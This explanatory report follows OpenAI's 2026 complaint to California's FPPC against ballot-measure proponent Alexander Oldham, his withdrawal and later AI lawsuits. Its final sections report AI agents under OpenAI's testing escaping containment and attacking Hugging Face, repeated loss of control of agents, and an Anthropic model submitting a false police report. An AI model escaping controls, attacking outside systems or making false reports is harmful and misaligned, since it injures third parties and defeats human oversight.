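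Some examples show where the line falls. Suppose CANI had helped Oldham in one of these ways:

- It paid the filing fees for both his measures. This would have been a contribution of $4,000, twice the amount that makes someone a committee once a petition circulates.
- It agreed with him to file on the same day, but spent nothing on his measures. Neither would have had anything to report.
- Its lawyers wrote his text for free. The FPPC's campaign manual excludes the cost of drafting, so this probably would not have been reportable either.
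- It paid for advertisements promoting his measures after he asked it to. Once the petitions were circulating, the cost would have been a contribution to his campaign.

The second and third examples would have made Oldham's denials false and embarrassed everyone involved, but they probably would not have violated the Political Reform Act. The complaint could therefore have failed even if OpenAI was right about coordination.

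Recent state advice on a different campaign illustrates the kind of connection that counts as coordination. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *First Quarter Update 2026* (2026) summarizes an advice letter to two committees that supported the same measure and had the same principal officer. The agency treated their efforts as coordinated because of that shared officer. Each committee had to report its payments for communications as nonmonetary contributions to the other, but an exception excused both from the separate report that large contributions normally require within ten days.

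Oldham and CANI had much less in common. They supported different measures with different proponents, and are not known to have shared an officer. The FPPC could still have found that they coordinated, but it would have needed other evidence, such as messages in which one side asked the other to pay for something.

Family connections matter even less under the Act, which does not treat a volunteer's unpaid work as a contribution. If Oldham's stepsister had advised him on weekends, neither of them would have had to report it. If she had worked on the measures as part of her job, Anthropic might have had to report her pay, but only if she spent more than a tenth of her paid time on them in a month. There is no evidence that she did either.

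### The shared filing date and Oldham's denial about CANI

Oldham said he had never heard of CANI. The evidence against him is mainly that his public benefit measure resembles Ramarao's, especially in its unusual plan to collect proposals from the public, and that both measures reached the Attorney General's office on the same day.

The filing date is weak evidence because anyone who hoped to reach the 2026 ballot had good reason to file by early December, and the first of the month was a natural day to choose. After the state's review, a measure filed on December 1 would have had ten weeks to collect signatures before the suggested deadline in April, while one filed in January might have had only five or six.

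OpenAI was working to the same calendar. According to Ballotpedia, it filed its own initiative on December 5 to regulate how chatbots interact with children. That measure competed with one from James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The four-day gap between OpenAI's filing and Oldham's does not suggest that they coordinated.

OpenAI also had a stake in whether Oldham's measures passed because it had its own initiative. That initiative and the Common Sense measure both had clauses that would have voided other AI safety measures on the same ballot, and the measure with the most votes would have prevailed. OpenAI and Common Sense merged their proposals in January. When OpenAI complained about Oldham, it was therefore sponsoring a competing initiative, and his measures would also have regulated it. OpenAI had several reasons to want Oldham's finances investigated, though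 this doesn't make its allegations any less likely to be true.

The similarity in the text is better evidence than the date, but it may have an innocent explanation. Chatbots often give similar ideas to people who ask similar questions. If Oldham and someone on Ramarao's side had both asked chatbots how the public could help set standards for an AI company, they might both have been advised to invite proposals. This is speculation, and a common human source is at least as plausible.

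Oldham's claim that he had never heard of CANI is a little surprising, because Ballotpedia and CalMatters had both discussed its measure together with his by the time he spoke to Politico. He may not have read the coverage, or may have known of the measure but not who was behind it. If messages between him and CANI ever emerged, the broad wording of his denial would harm him more than the contact itself.

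### CANI's alleged failure to report contributions

The allegation against CANI was the most substantial part of the complaint, because CANI had plainly been running a campaign that cost money. Ramarao had lawyers, a long, technical text and a campaign website, and OpenAI could reasonably infer that somebody was paying for them.

Showing that anyone had missed a deadline was harder. Drafting, which may well have been CANI's largest expense, is exempt, and the other costs become reportable only after circulation begins. In February, OpenAI therefore had to show that CANI had begun circulating its petition and then failed to register or report in time. Even then, CANI might have spent too little to have to name its donors.

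The case against Oldham had the same timing problem. Even if he had a backer's money and began circulating on February 4, the first day the law allowed, he had until about February 14 to register a committee. OpenAI complained on or around February 23, so any failure to register would have been about nine days old. If he never circulated a petition, as his description of the project suggests, he had no committee to register.

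OpenAI couldn't reasonably be expected to prove a secret payment before asking for an investigation, since a complainant can't see anyone's bank records and the California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) can subpoena them. But the FPPC does expect complainants to connect their evidence to a violation. Its *Electronic Complaint System* tells them to explain which allegation each document supports and why it is relevant. A document proving that Oldham's stepsister worked at Anthropic would not show that anyone had made a secret payment. OpenAI needed a lead about money, and the obvious place to start was the $4,000 in filing fees for Oldham's measures. If Oldham had paid the fees himself, a bank statement could have confirmed it in minutes.

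A case that the California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) concluded in early 2026 shows the kind of evidence that can prove a violation. Before the 2021 recall election for Governor Newsom, John Kruger gave $500,000 to a committee that supported the recall, through a company called Prov 3:9 LLC. The FPPC identified the donor, the company that concealed him, the committee that received the money and the amount. It found three violations and imposed a fine of $15,000, or 3 percent of the contribution, more than four years after the election.

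The accusation would have been similar if someone had used Oldham to hide their support for his measures. OpenAI had identified Oldham as a possible recipient and several possible secret donors, but it had not identified a payment or an amount, and the possible donors had little connection to one another.

The penalties would probably have been small if Oldham's only offense had been late paperwork. According to the same update, the FPPC fined a local ballot measure committee in Redding $473 for failing to correct its registration, missing a quarterly statement, leaving expenditures off two other reports and misreporting a contribution.

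## Oldham's withdrawal and the dispute over intimidation

Oldham withdrew both measures about a day after OpenAI complained about him to the FPPC. He told Politico that he did so "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", SFist reported. SFist's account of the interview includes no example of a threat. It does say that OpenAI looked into his family and then reported him to a state agency. As a private citizen, he may reasonably have found that intimidating even if OpenAI never threatened him.

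### The last week of February

The main events took four days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, February 23 | OpenAI apparently files its complaint |
| Tuesday, February 24 | Oldham withdraws both measures, according to Politico's interview |
| Thursday, February 26 | The Secretary of State's office tells county election officials that he has withdrawn them |

The New York Post's report on the complaint and Politico's interview with Oldham also came out that week.

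Sources seem to disagree about the date of the withdrawal. SFist reported that it happened on a Tuesday, while Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* gives February 26, a Thursday. Most likely, Oldham acted on Tuesday and the state announced it two days later. Joan Hackeling, who coordinates initiatives for the Secretary of State, wrote on February 26 in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26045* (2026) that the proponent "has withdrawn" the public benefit measure, but she did not say when. She sent the same notice about the AI Safety Commission measure in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (2026).

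Ballotpedia takes its timelines from the Secretary of State's records, so it probably used the date of these notices. It seems to have done something similar with an earlier date that month, listing the AI Safety Commission measure as cleared for signatures on February 5, although the official summary is dated February 4.

The FPPC's normal deadline for notifying Oldham was Thursday, so he may have withdrawn before he received anything from the agency. Its staff had almost certainly not yet decided whether the complaint had merit. SFist doesn't explain how Oldham learned of the complaint. If a reporter told him, the press call was part of the pressure he felt, although OpenAI's complaint would have prompted the call.

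### Oldham's account of himself

Oldham presented himself as someone who had proposed an idea without a plan to get it passed. He avoided reporters at first, but later told Politico he feared that "a big world of AI is a big world of zero accountability". He had expected people to either like his proposals or ignore them. He called himself naive for thinking that he "could just put an idea out for people to look at", and said he wanted no more negative consequences.

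Oldham's conduct mostly fits this. He withdrew after 20 of the 180 days he had to collect signatures, and there is no sign that he had started collecting them. Qualifying even one measure would probably have cost more than $7 million. He also dealt with the state himself, while Ramarao used a law firm.

Some of the record fits less well with the idea that Oldham only wanted people to read his proposals. The filing fees came to $4,000, and he could have published the text online for free. He also amended one of the measures, and the new text prepares for lawsuits in more detail than that aim required. It lists "core provisions" that should survive if a court struck down the rest: registration, the commission itself, the safety category and the penalties. The list also includes the commission's general power to delay companies' new systems. It leaves out help for displaced workers and the detailed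 rules for certifying companies and delaying their systems, apparently because somebody had considered which parts were hardest to defend.

But a chatbot will produce this kind of clause for anyone who asks it to protect a draft law from legal challenges, and Oldham said he had used chatbots for the legal details. The section on federal law also looks like the work of someone without a lawyer. Under one paragraph, the measure doesn't apply wherever it would "conflict with or frustrate" federal requirements. Under the next, it gives way only if a federal law expressly overrides state AI rules or if obeying both laws is impossible. The two paragraphs therefore conflict if the measure frustrates a federal law that doesn't expressly override it and obeying both is possible. In any case, a state can't decide for itself when federal law overrides its own.

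The filings therefore support Oldham's claim that he worked without professionals better than his claim that he never meant the proposals seriously. He may have had no campaign but still written the proposals with some care, hoping that someone with money would take them up. The filings do not show who paid the fees.

### What OpenAI did and what others did

SFist's report supports the claims that OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and asked the FPPC to investigate the connections the company found. Both steps were lawful. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes filing a complaint with a state agency or filing an initiative.

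Other people added to the pressure on Oldham, including people in AI policy who had questioned him about his proposals. Wolffe had already drawn attention to him by naming him in the *Sacramento Bee* in December, two months before OpenAI complained. Oldham's word "primarily" suggests that he didn't hold OpenAI solely responsible.

OpenAI could still have foreseen much of what followed its complaint. A dispute between a leading AI company and an unknown man with a relative at its main rival was bound to interest reporters. Anthropic also objected to the complaint, though it competes with OpenAI and so is hardly neutral.

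Oldham accused OpenAI of threats and intimidation. There is no public evidence of threats, and SFist mentions no letter or message from OpenAI warning him to stop. There is some evidence that he was intimidated, since he dropped both measures almost at once and said he did so because he feared further consequences. That shows how the complaint affected him, but not whether OpenAI intended that effect. OpenAI's statement did not address the accusation, and SFist's article includes no reply to it from the company.

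OpenAI would have gained little by scaring Oldham into withdrawing. His measures had almost no chance of reaching the ballot without a rich backer, and if he had one, driving him out would not have revealed who it was. The complaint makes more sense as an attempt to learn who was funding CANI. If so, Oldham was a possible lead, and OpenAI may have given little thought to how the complaint would affect him. But if OpenAI sincerely believed that he had a rich backer, it would also have overestimated the threat from his measures and had more reason to want them withdrawn.

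OpenAI's reputation affected how people heard the charge, because critics had already accused it of intimidation after it subpoenaed small nonprofits in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's work but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. This history makes Oldham's account more plausible, but he could also have been repeating a familiar accusation, so the history is weak evidence of what happened in February.

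### Why OpenAI's suspicions were plausible in 2026

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides of an expensive political fight over AI regulation. On February 12, eleven days before the complaint, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The opposing network, Leading the Future, was built around super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It had raised more than $125 million from a few very wealthy AI investors, including OpenAI's leaders, to elect opponents of AI regulation, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

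In June, groups tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fought over a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the winner wanted nothing to do with either side. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that super PACs opposed to regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. None of this was known in February, when OpenAI had reason to wonder whether Anthropic's money was also behind the California measures.

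The rivalry makes hidden funding more plausible, but it is not evidence that Oldham received any. Anthropic was willing to announce its donation to Public First Action, so it had less need to work through an employee's stepbrother.

People also disagree about when an individual's politics reveal an employer's. OpenAI's leaders support Leading the Future as private individuals, but Obsolete reported that Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said congressional offices treat the network's wishes as OpenAI's. Such inferences can be badly wrong. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Alex Bores to lose the Manhattan primary, while OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Mission Local found Anthropic's staff and executives much more united, so a political donation from an Anthropic employee might be better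 evidence of the company's politics, though Oldham's stepsister is not known to have given him anything.

Neither side in the dispute discloses all its donors. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in May that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had used shell companies to hide their spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* makes a similar criticism of the other side, including Public First Action. It also notes that Leading the Future funds its own group, Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors.

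OpenAI has faced the same accusation it made against CANI. Daily AI News, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reported that OpenAI was secretly funding a California children's safety coalition that promoted legislation the company supported, and that coalition members were surprised to find out. If the report is right, OpenAI was less open about its own funding than it wanted its critics to be, but voters would still have just as much interest in knowing who funded CANI.

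### The argument for disclosure

Voters can use this information to decide how to vote. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed people in Los Angeles County after the 1988 election, when California's ballot had five competing insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like those who had studied the details. Few voters would have read all of Oldham's text or Ramarao's, and many would have found it useful to know whether an AI company was paying for one.

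The proponent's name doesn't reliably show who is behind an initiative, because California allows only individual voters to be proponents. A company or association that wants an initiative must find a person to file it. In a 2015 case about a city measure in Chula Vista, a federal appeals court upheld this rule and a requirement that petitions carry the proponent's name. An unfamiliar proponent could therefore have come up with the measure or be filing it for someone else, and OpenAI had reason to wonder which was true of Oldham.

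It also helps to ask early who is paying for a petition, because voters decide whether to sign months before an election and benefit most from knowing while the petition is circulating. A regulator that waits until the campaign ends can still punish concealment, but too late to inform the people who signed.

### The argument about deterrence

The courts have given more protection to individuals who spend little or nothing. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. A school official complained to the state elections commission, which fined McIntyre $100. The US Supreme Court ruled for her in 1995, holding that Ohio could not ban anonymous leaflets of this kind. The Court distinguished the leaflets from campaign spending, where states have more freedom to require disclosure.

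A Colorado case is closer to Oldham's. Some residents put up yard signs opposing a plan for the town of Parker to annex their neighborhood, and supporters of the plan complained that the residents had failed to register as a political committee. Apart from legal fees, the sums involved were under $1,000. In 2010 a federal appeals court decided that the public gained too little from disclosure on this scale to justify the burden, which included hiring a lawyer. The ruling doesn't bind California, but the court recognized the danger that Oldham's supporters would point to, which is that people on one side of a local vote can use disclosure law against neighbors on the other.

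These rulings bear on how much the state should demand of someone who has raised no money, and California already demands little. They would not have given Oldham a right to secrecy. He put his name on a proposed law and could not reasonably expect to avoid questions about himself.

Someone who has followed the law will probably still want a lawyer when a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars accuses them under oath, even if the likely outcome is a letter closing the case. The complainant risks much less. OpenAI made its complaint under penalty of perjury, but perjury covers only false statements, and Oldham's family connections were real. The oath does little to discourage a complaint that draws a weak inference from true facts.

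In California, FPPC staff screen campaign finance complaints before any hearing, a safeguard that Colorado lacked. Colorado sent every private complaint straight to a hearing until a federal judge struck down the system in 2018. But California's screening comes too late for someone who mainly fears publicity, because the press can learn of a complaint before staff finish screening it.

OpenAI had gentler options. It could have limited its complaint to CANI, against which it had a stronger case, and written to Oldham to ask who had paid his filing fees. It could also have waited a few weeks, since a paid signature drive large enough to reach the November ballot would have been easy to notice and would have triggered reporting duties. If it had waited, some voters would have signed before they knew who was paying, but this was a minor drawback because Oldham had apparently collected no signatures.

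The state could also reduce the need for such complaints by requiring some disclosure before petitions circulate. If proponents had been required to declare at filing who had paid the fee and whether anyone had paid for the drafting, OpenAI could have read Oldham's answer in December. A false answer would have given the FPPC a specific statement to investigate.

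## What followed from March to December 2026

Oldham's withdrawal ended his two measures but not OpenAI's complaint, because the FPPC can investigate a campaign after it ends. No outcome, including any letter clearing Oldham, had become public by early December 2026.

### The complaint at the FPPC

OpenAI's complaint was one of 99 sworn complaints that the Fair Political Practices Commission received in January and February, according to the commission's *Executive Staff Reports* (2026). The reports name the people the commission proposes to fine but give only totals for the complaints it rejects, so a rejection could easily have gone unnoticed.

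If the complaint arrived on February 23, staff at the Fair Political Practices Commission were due to send OpenAI a first response by March 9, though they often take longer. The commission reported that staff opened 152 cases and rejected 219 complaints and referrals in March and April, a rejection rate of 59 percent. The rate for complaints alone may have been higher, since referrals usually come from officials who can point to a missing form.

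The accusation against Oldham was likely to be rejected because he had apparently never circulated a petition. The one against CANI was more likely to succeed because its measure was still eligible for signatures.

If the FPPC did open a case, it may well still be working on it. The agency had about 1,031 pending cases in August. It reported that 265 of the cases open at the end of June dated from 2025 and 220 from 2024. One case in the August report has a 2024 file number and began with a sworn complaint about the committee behind a cannabis initiative in Humboldt County. The committee had registered late and failed to report some contributions properly, and the penalty was $2,869.

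In April, OpenAI also wrote to Attorney General Rob Bonta alleging that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had colluded against it, ArcaMax reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described a coordinated effort to undermine OpenAI as a competitor and obstruct its public interest mission. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter, and spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond.

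### No AI initiative reached the ballot

Californians had filed five initiatives on AI by December 2025, and all of them failed or were withdrawn:

| Measure | Proponent | Declared backer | Date of official summary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety, original version (25-0025) | James Steyer | Common Sense Media | December 26, 2025 | Failed July 7 |
| Nonprofit conversion measure (25-0032) | Poornima Ramarao | CANI | February 4 | Failed August 14 |
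| Public benefit measure (25-0033) | Alexander Oldham | None | February 4 | Withdrawn in February |
| AI Safety Commission measure (25-0034) | Alexander Oldham | None | February 4 | Withdrawn in February |
| Child safety, merged version (25-0036) | Thomas Hiltachk | OpenAI and Common Sense Media | February 10 | Failed August 21 |

On June 25, the California Secretary of State (2026) certified 14 measures for the November election, none of which concerned AI. The closest to this dispute was a proposal from the legislature on public financing of campaigns, which would amend the Political Reform Act.

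The nonprofit conversion measure failed at the first stage of signature checking. Hackeling (2026), in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26212*, told counties that fewer than the required 546,651 signatures had been filed statewide, but did not say how many, so the number could have been zero.

Ramarao's campaign probably never collected a quarter of the signatures it needed, or about 137,000. The California Secretary of State's list of failed measures notes when a campaign reported reaching that point. Ramarao's measure has no such note, though a failed amendment about contracts with attorneys does. At the average price in 2024, collecting a quarter of the signatures would have cost about $2.1 million.

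The petition's failure counts somewhat against OpenAI's suspicion that CANI had a very rich backer, since someone like Musk could easily have paid the roughly $8 million for the whole petition. But a backer might have paid for the lawyers and then lost interest, decided that the schedule was hopeless, or been put off by the attention that OpenAI's complaint attracted. It is unclear whether CANI registered a committee for the petition or how much money it raised, so the failure is weak evidence of who had been paying for its work up to then.

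### OpenAI's own initiative

Steyer's group, Common Sense Media, proposed its ballot initiative after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill with similar aims that the group had written. The initiative would have kept children away from AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots, and allowed new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children. According to CalMatters, OpenAI's competing initiative of December 2025 was based on a bill that Newsom had signed. It would therefore presumably have added fewer new requirements.

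The two texts also differed in how easily legislators could amend them. Steyer's required a simple majority of the legislature, while OpenAI's required two-thirds, as Ballotpedia reported. A two-thirds rule makes a law harder to weaken, but also harder to strengthen.

On January 9 the two sponsors agreed on a single text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure, which would have required companies to identify young users, prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependency or simulating romance with them, and stop targeting ads at children. Parents would have gained more control, and independent auditors would have reported to the Attorney General every year. The merged version dropped the original's bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. The official summary mentions enforcement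 by the Attorney General but no longer mentions penalties in lawsuits over harm to individual children.

Lehane said the partnership gave OpenAI the benefit of Common Sense Media's credibility with parents and lawmakers, and that trust mattered for the "societal license to be able to operate", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

Other child safety advocates thought Common Sense Media had lent its credibility for too little in return. One complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without groups that had been working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on stronger legislation, LAist reported. Common Sense Media didn't directly answer these concerns, but said the measure would be the country's strongest law of its kind, whether voters or legislators passed it.

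Neither OpenAI nor Common Sense Media appears in the official record, which lists Thomas Hiltachk as proponent of a measure whose summary matches the merged text and whose number fits OpenAI's December filing date. OpenAI was therefore using the ordinary arrangement it suspected in Oldham's case, in which an individual files an initiative for someone else, except that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had announced their support.

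By March the sponsors had evidently shelved the petition without formally withdrawing it. That month a coalition of child safety and technology policy groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the petition "fully". EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that joined the letter, argued that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they linked to ChatGPT, and the groups wrote that a company with this record should not write the rules.

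Formal withdrawal mattered because a dormant petition can still be useful in negotiations. Until June 25, OpenAI could in principle have revived the drive if it was willing to pay enough, and legislators writing their own bill would have had to consider that. Critics wanted that possibility removed. Oldham had withdrawn his measures in writing, but the OpenAI measure remained pending until August 21, when it failed for lack of signatures. *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26185* (Hackeling, 2026) records that Steyer's original version had expired in July.

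The issue then moved to the legislature, where Bauer-Kahan, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 1119, a bill on children's use of chatbots. On March 26, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Steyer praised their proposal for "putting real limits on manipulation," so OpenAI's partner was now publicly supporting the legislative route.

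SB 1119 required companies to determine users' ages and give parents tools to limit how children use chatbots, much as the merged initiative would have. Legislators passed it at the end of August. Sam Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation the week before, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which credited Politico. On September 10, Newsom signed a group of child safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). SB 1119 was very probably among them.

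### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Outside child safety, California had chosen fairly light oversight. SB 53 required developers to publish their safety practices, the 2025 memorandum gave Bonta regular access to OpenAI's executives, and a new law provided for independent evaluators. None of these let a state agency hold back a new model. When one of OpenAI's experiments went wrong, Bonta relied on general laws that predate the AI industry.

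Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on November 16, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case centers on the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. He had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta relied on two legal theories. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. His main allegations, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, are these:

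- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models, with some protections removed, in an environment they could escape.
- It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
- It assured the public that such tests ran under strict control while failing to follow its own policies.
- It obstructed his investigation by withholding details and sending mostly material that was already public.

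He also alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had acknowledged the escape in August and said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

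The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. The gap between 27 and 80 does not prove deception by itself, since some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack, so Bonta needs to show that the company's statements misled people.

The nuisance claim is bolder. Although the attack ended after about two and a half days, Bonta argues that the danger continues because the testing does. California courts have ruled inconsistently on nuisance claims against whole lines of business. Former makers of lead paint settled a nuisance case brought by local governments for $305 million in 2019, but a judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

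Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. How much that amounts to depends almost entirely on how the court counts. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be

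80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is negligible for OpenAI. In deception cases, though, California courts have often counted the people deceived. A million misled users would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Judges have discretion to set a much lower figure, so the court orders may matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI also sued in San Francisco in November, apparently a few days before Bonta. The four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure would have covered the same five companies in February. One of the groups' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025.

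The groups relied only on the Unfair Competition Law and asked for court orders rather than damages. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they argued that the companies are building systems they can't reliably control and that some have already broken the law. They cited OpenAI's July incident and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

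Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Such remarks make it hard for the companies to deny that they knew of the risks, but an executive's guess about the future does not establish that a particular business practice is unlawful today.

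Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California voters added this requirement for private plaintiffs to the Unfair Competition Law in 2004. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet it if it diverted staff time to counter the practice. The groups might be able to show this, but they will have to document the diverted time.

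Pusateri's answer to Bonta could hurt OpenAI in this second case. If every major laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI can complain that the state singled it out, but the advocacy groups can also argue that all five companies should be restrained.

### How the lawsuits compare with Oldham's powers

Oldham's measures could not have affected the July incident, because voters would not have decided on them until November 3 and the AI Safety Commission would have had until May 2027 to start work. It is more useful to consider how the measures might have affected a similar incident some years later.

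Suppose that in 2028 an uncertified developer plans to train and test a powerful model in an environment poorly isolated from the internet. Under the AI Safety Commission measure, the developer would have to give notice if the work counted as a capability expansion, and the commission could order a delay if a certified rival already had better containment. If no certified rival did, the commission would need grounds for an emergency order, and it might not recognize the danger until an agent had escaped.

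The public benefit measure would have required approval for a substantial expansion. The official descriptions mention no comparison with a certified rival, so the regulator could have refused approval even if the whole industry was careless. But it probably covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same experiment at Google or Meta would have gone ahead without permission.

Advance review also depends on what a regulator can see. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and overlooked warnings during its tests. A commission that had read those policies beforehand might have found them adequate. To catch the alleged failures, it would have needed to audit the tests. Oldham's measures allowed that, but it would have required skilled staff and good timing.

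A lawsuit has the advantage of addressing something that has already happened. Bonta can use the court's authority to obtain internal records, and a judge can fit an order to the failures he proves. But a lawsuit is slower. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. An emergency order under the AI Safety Commission measure would have taken effect immediately and, even with a 60-day extension, would have expired before he sued. He could have asked a court for a temporary order sooner, but he would have needed facts that he says OpenAI withheld. Oldham's commission would at least have started with a registration file, the company's safety plan and the power to demand more information.

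The choice of system would also affect who is harmed by mistakes. Under a notice or approval system, an overcautious regulator can delay a company's harmless model by months. If the state instead sues afterwards, a company can usually keep working until a judge orders otherwise, and outsiders bear the risk if its safeguards are still poor.

If Bonta wins, the court could narrow this difference by requiring specific containment measures or outside checks before OpenAI runs further dangerous tests. That would be a form of advance control, supervised by a judge instead of a commission. The order would bind only OpenAI, unless the advocacy groups win similar orders against its competitors.
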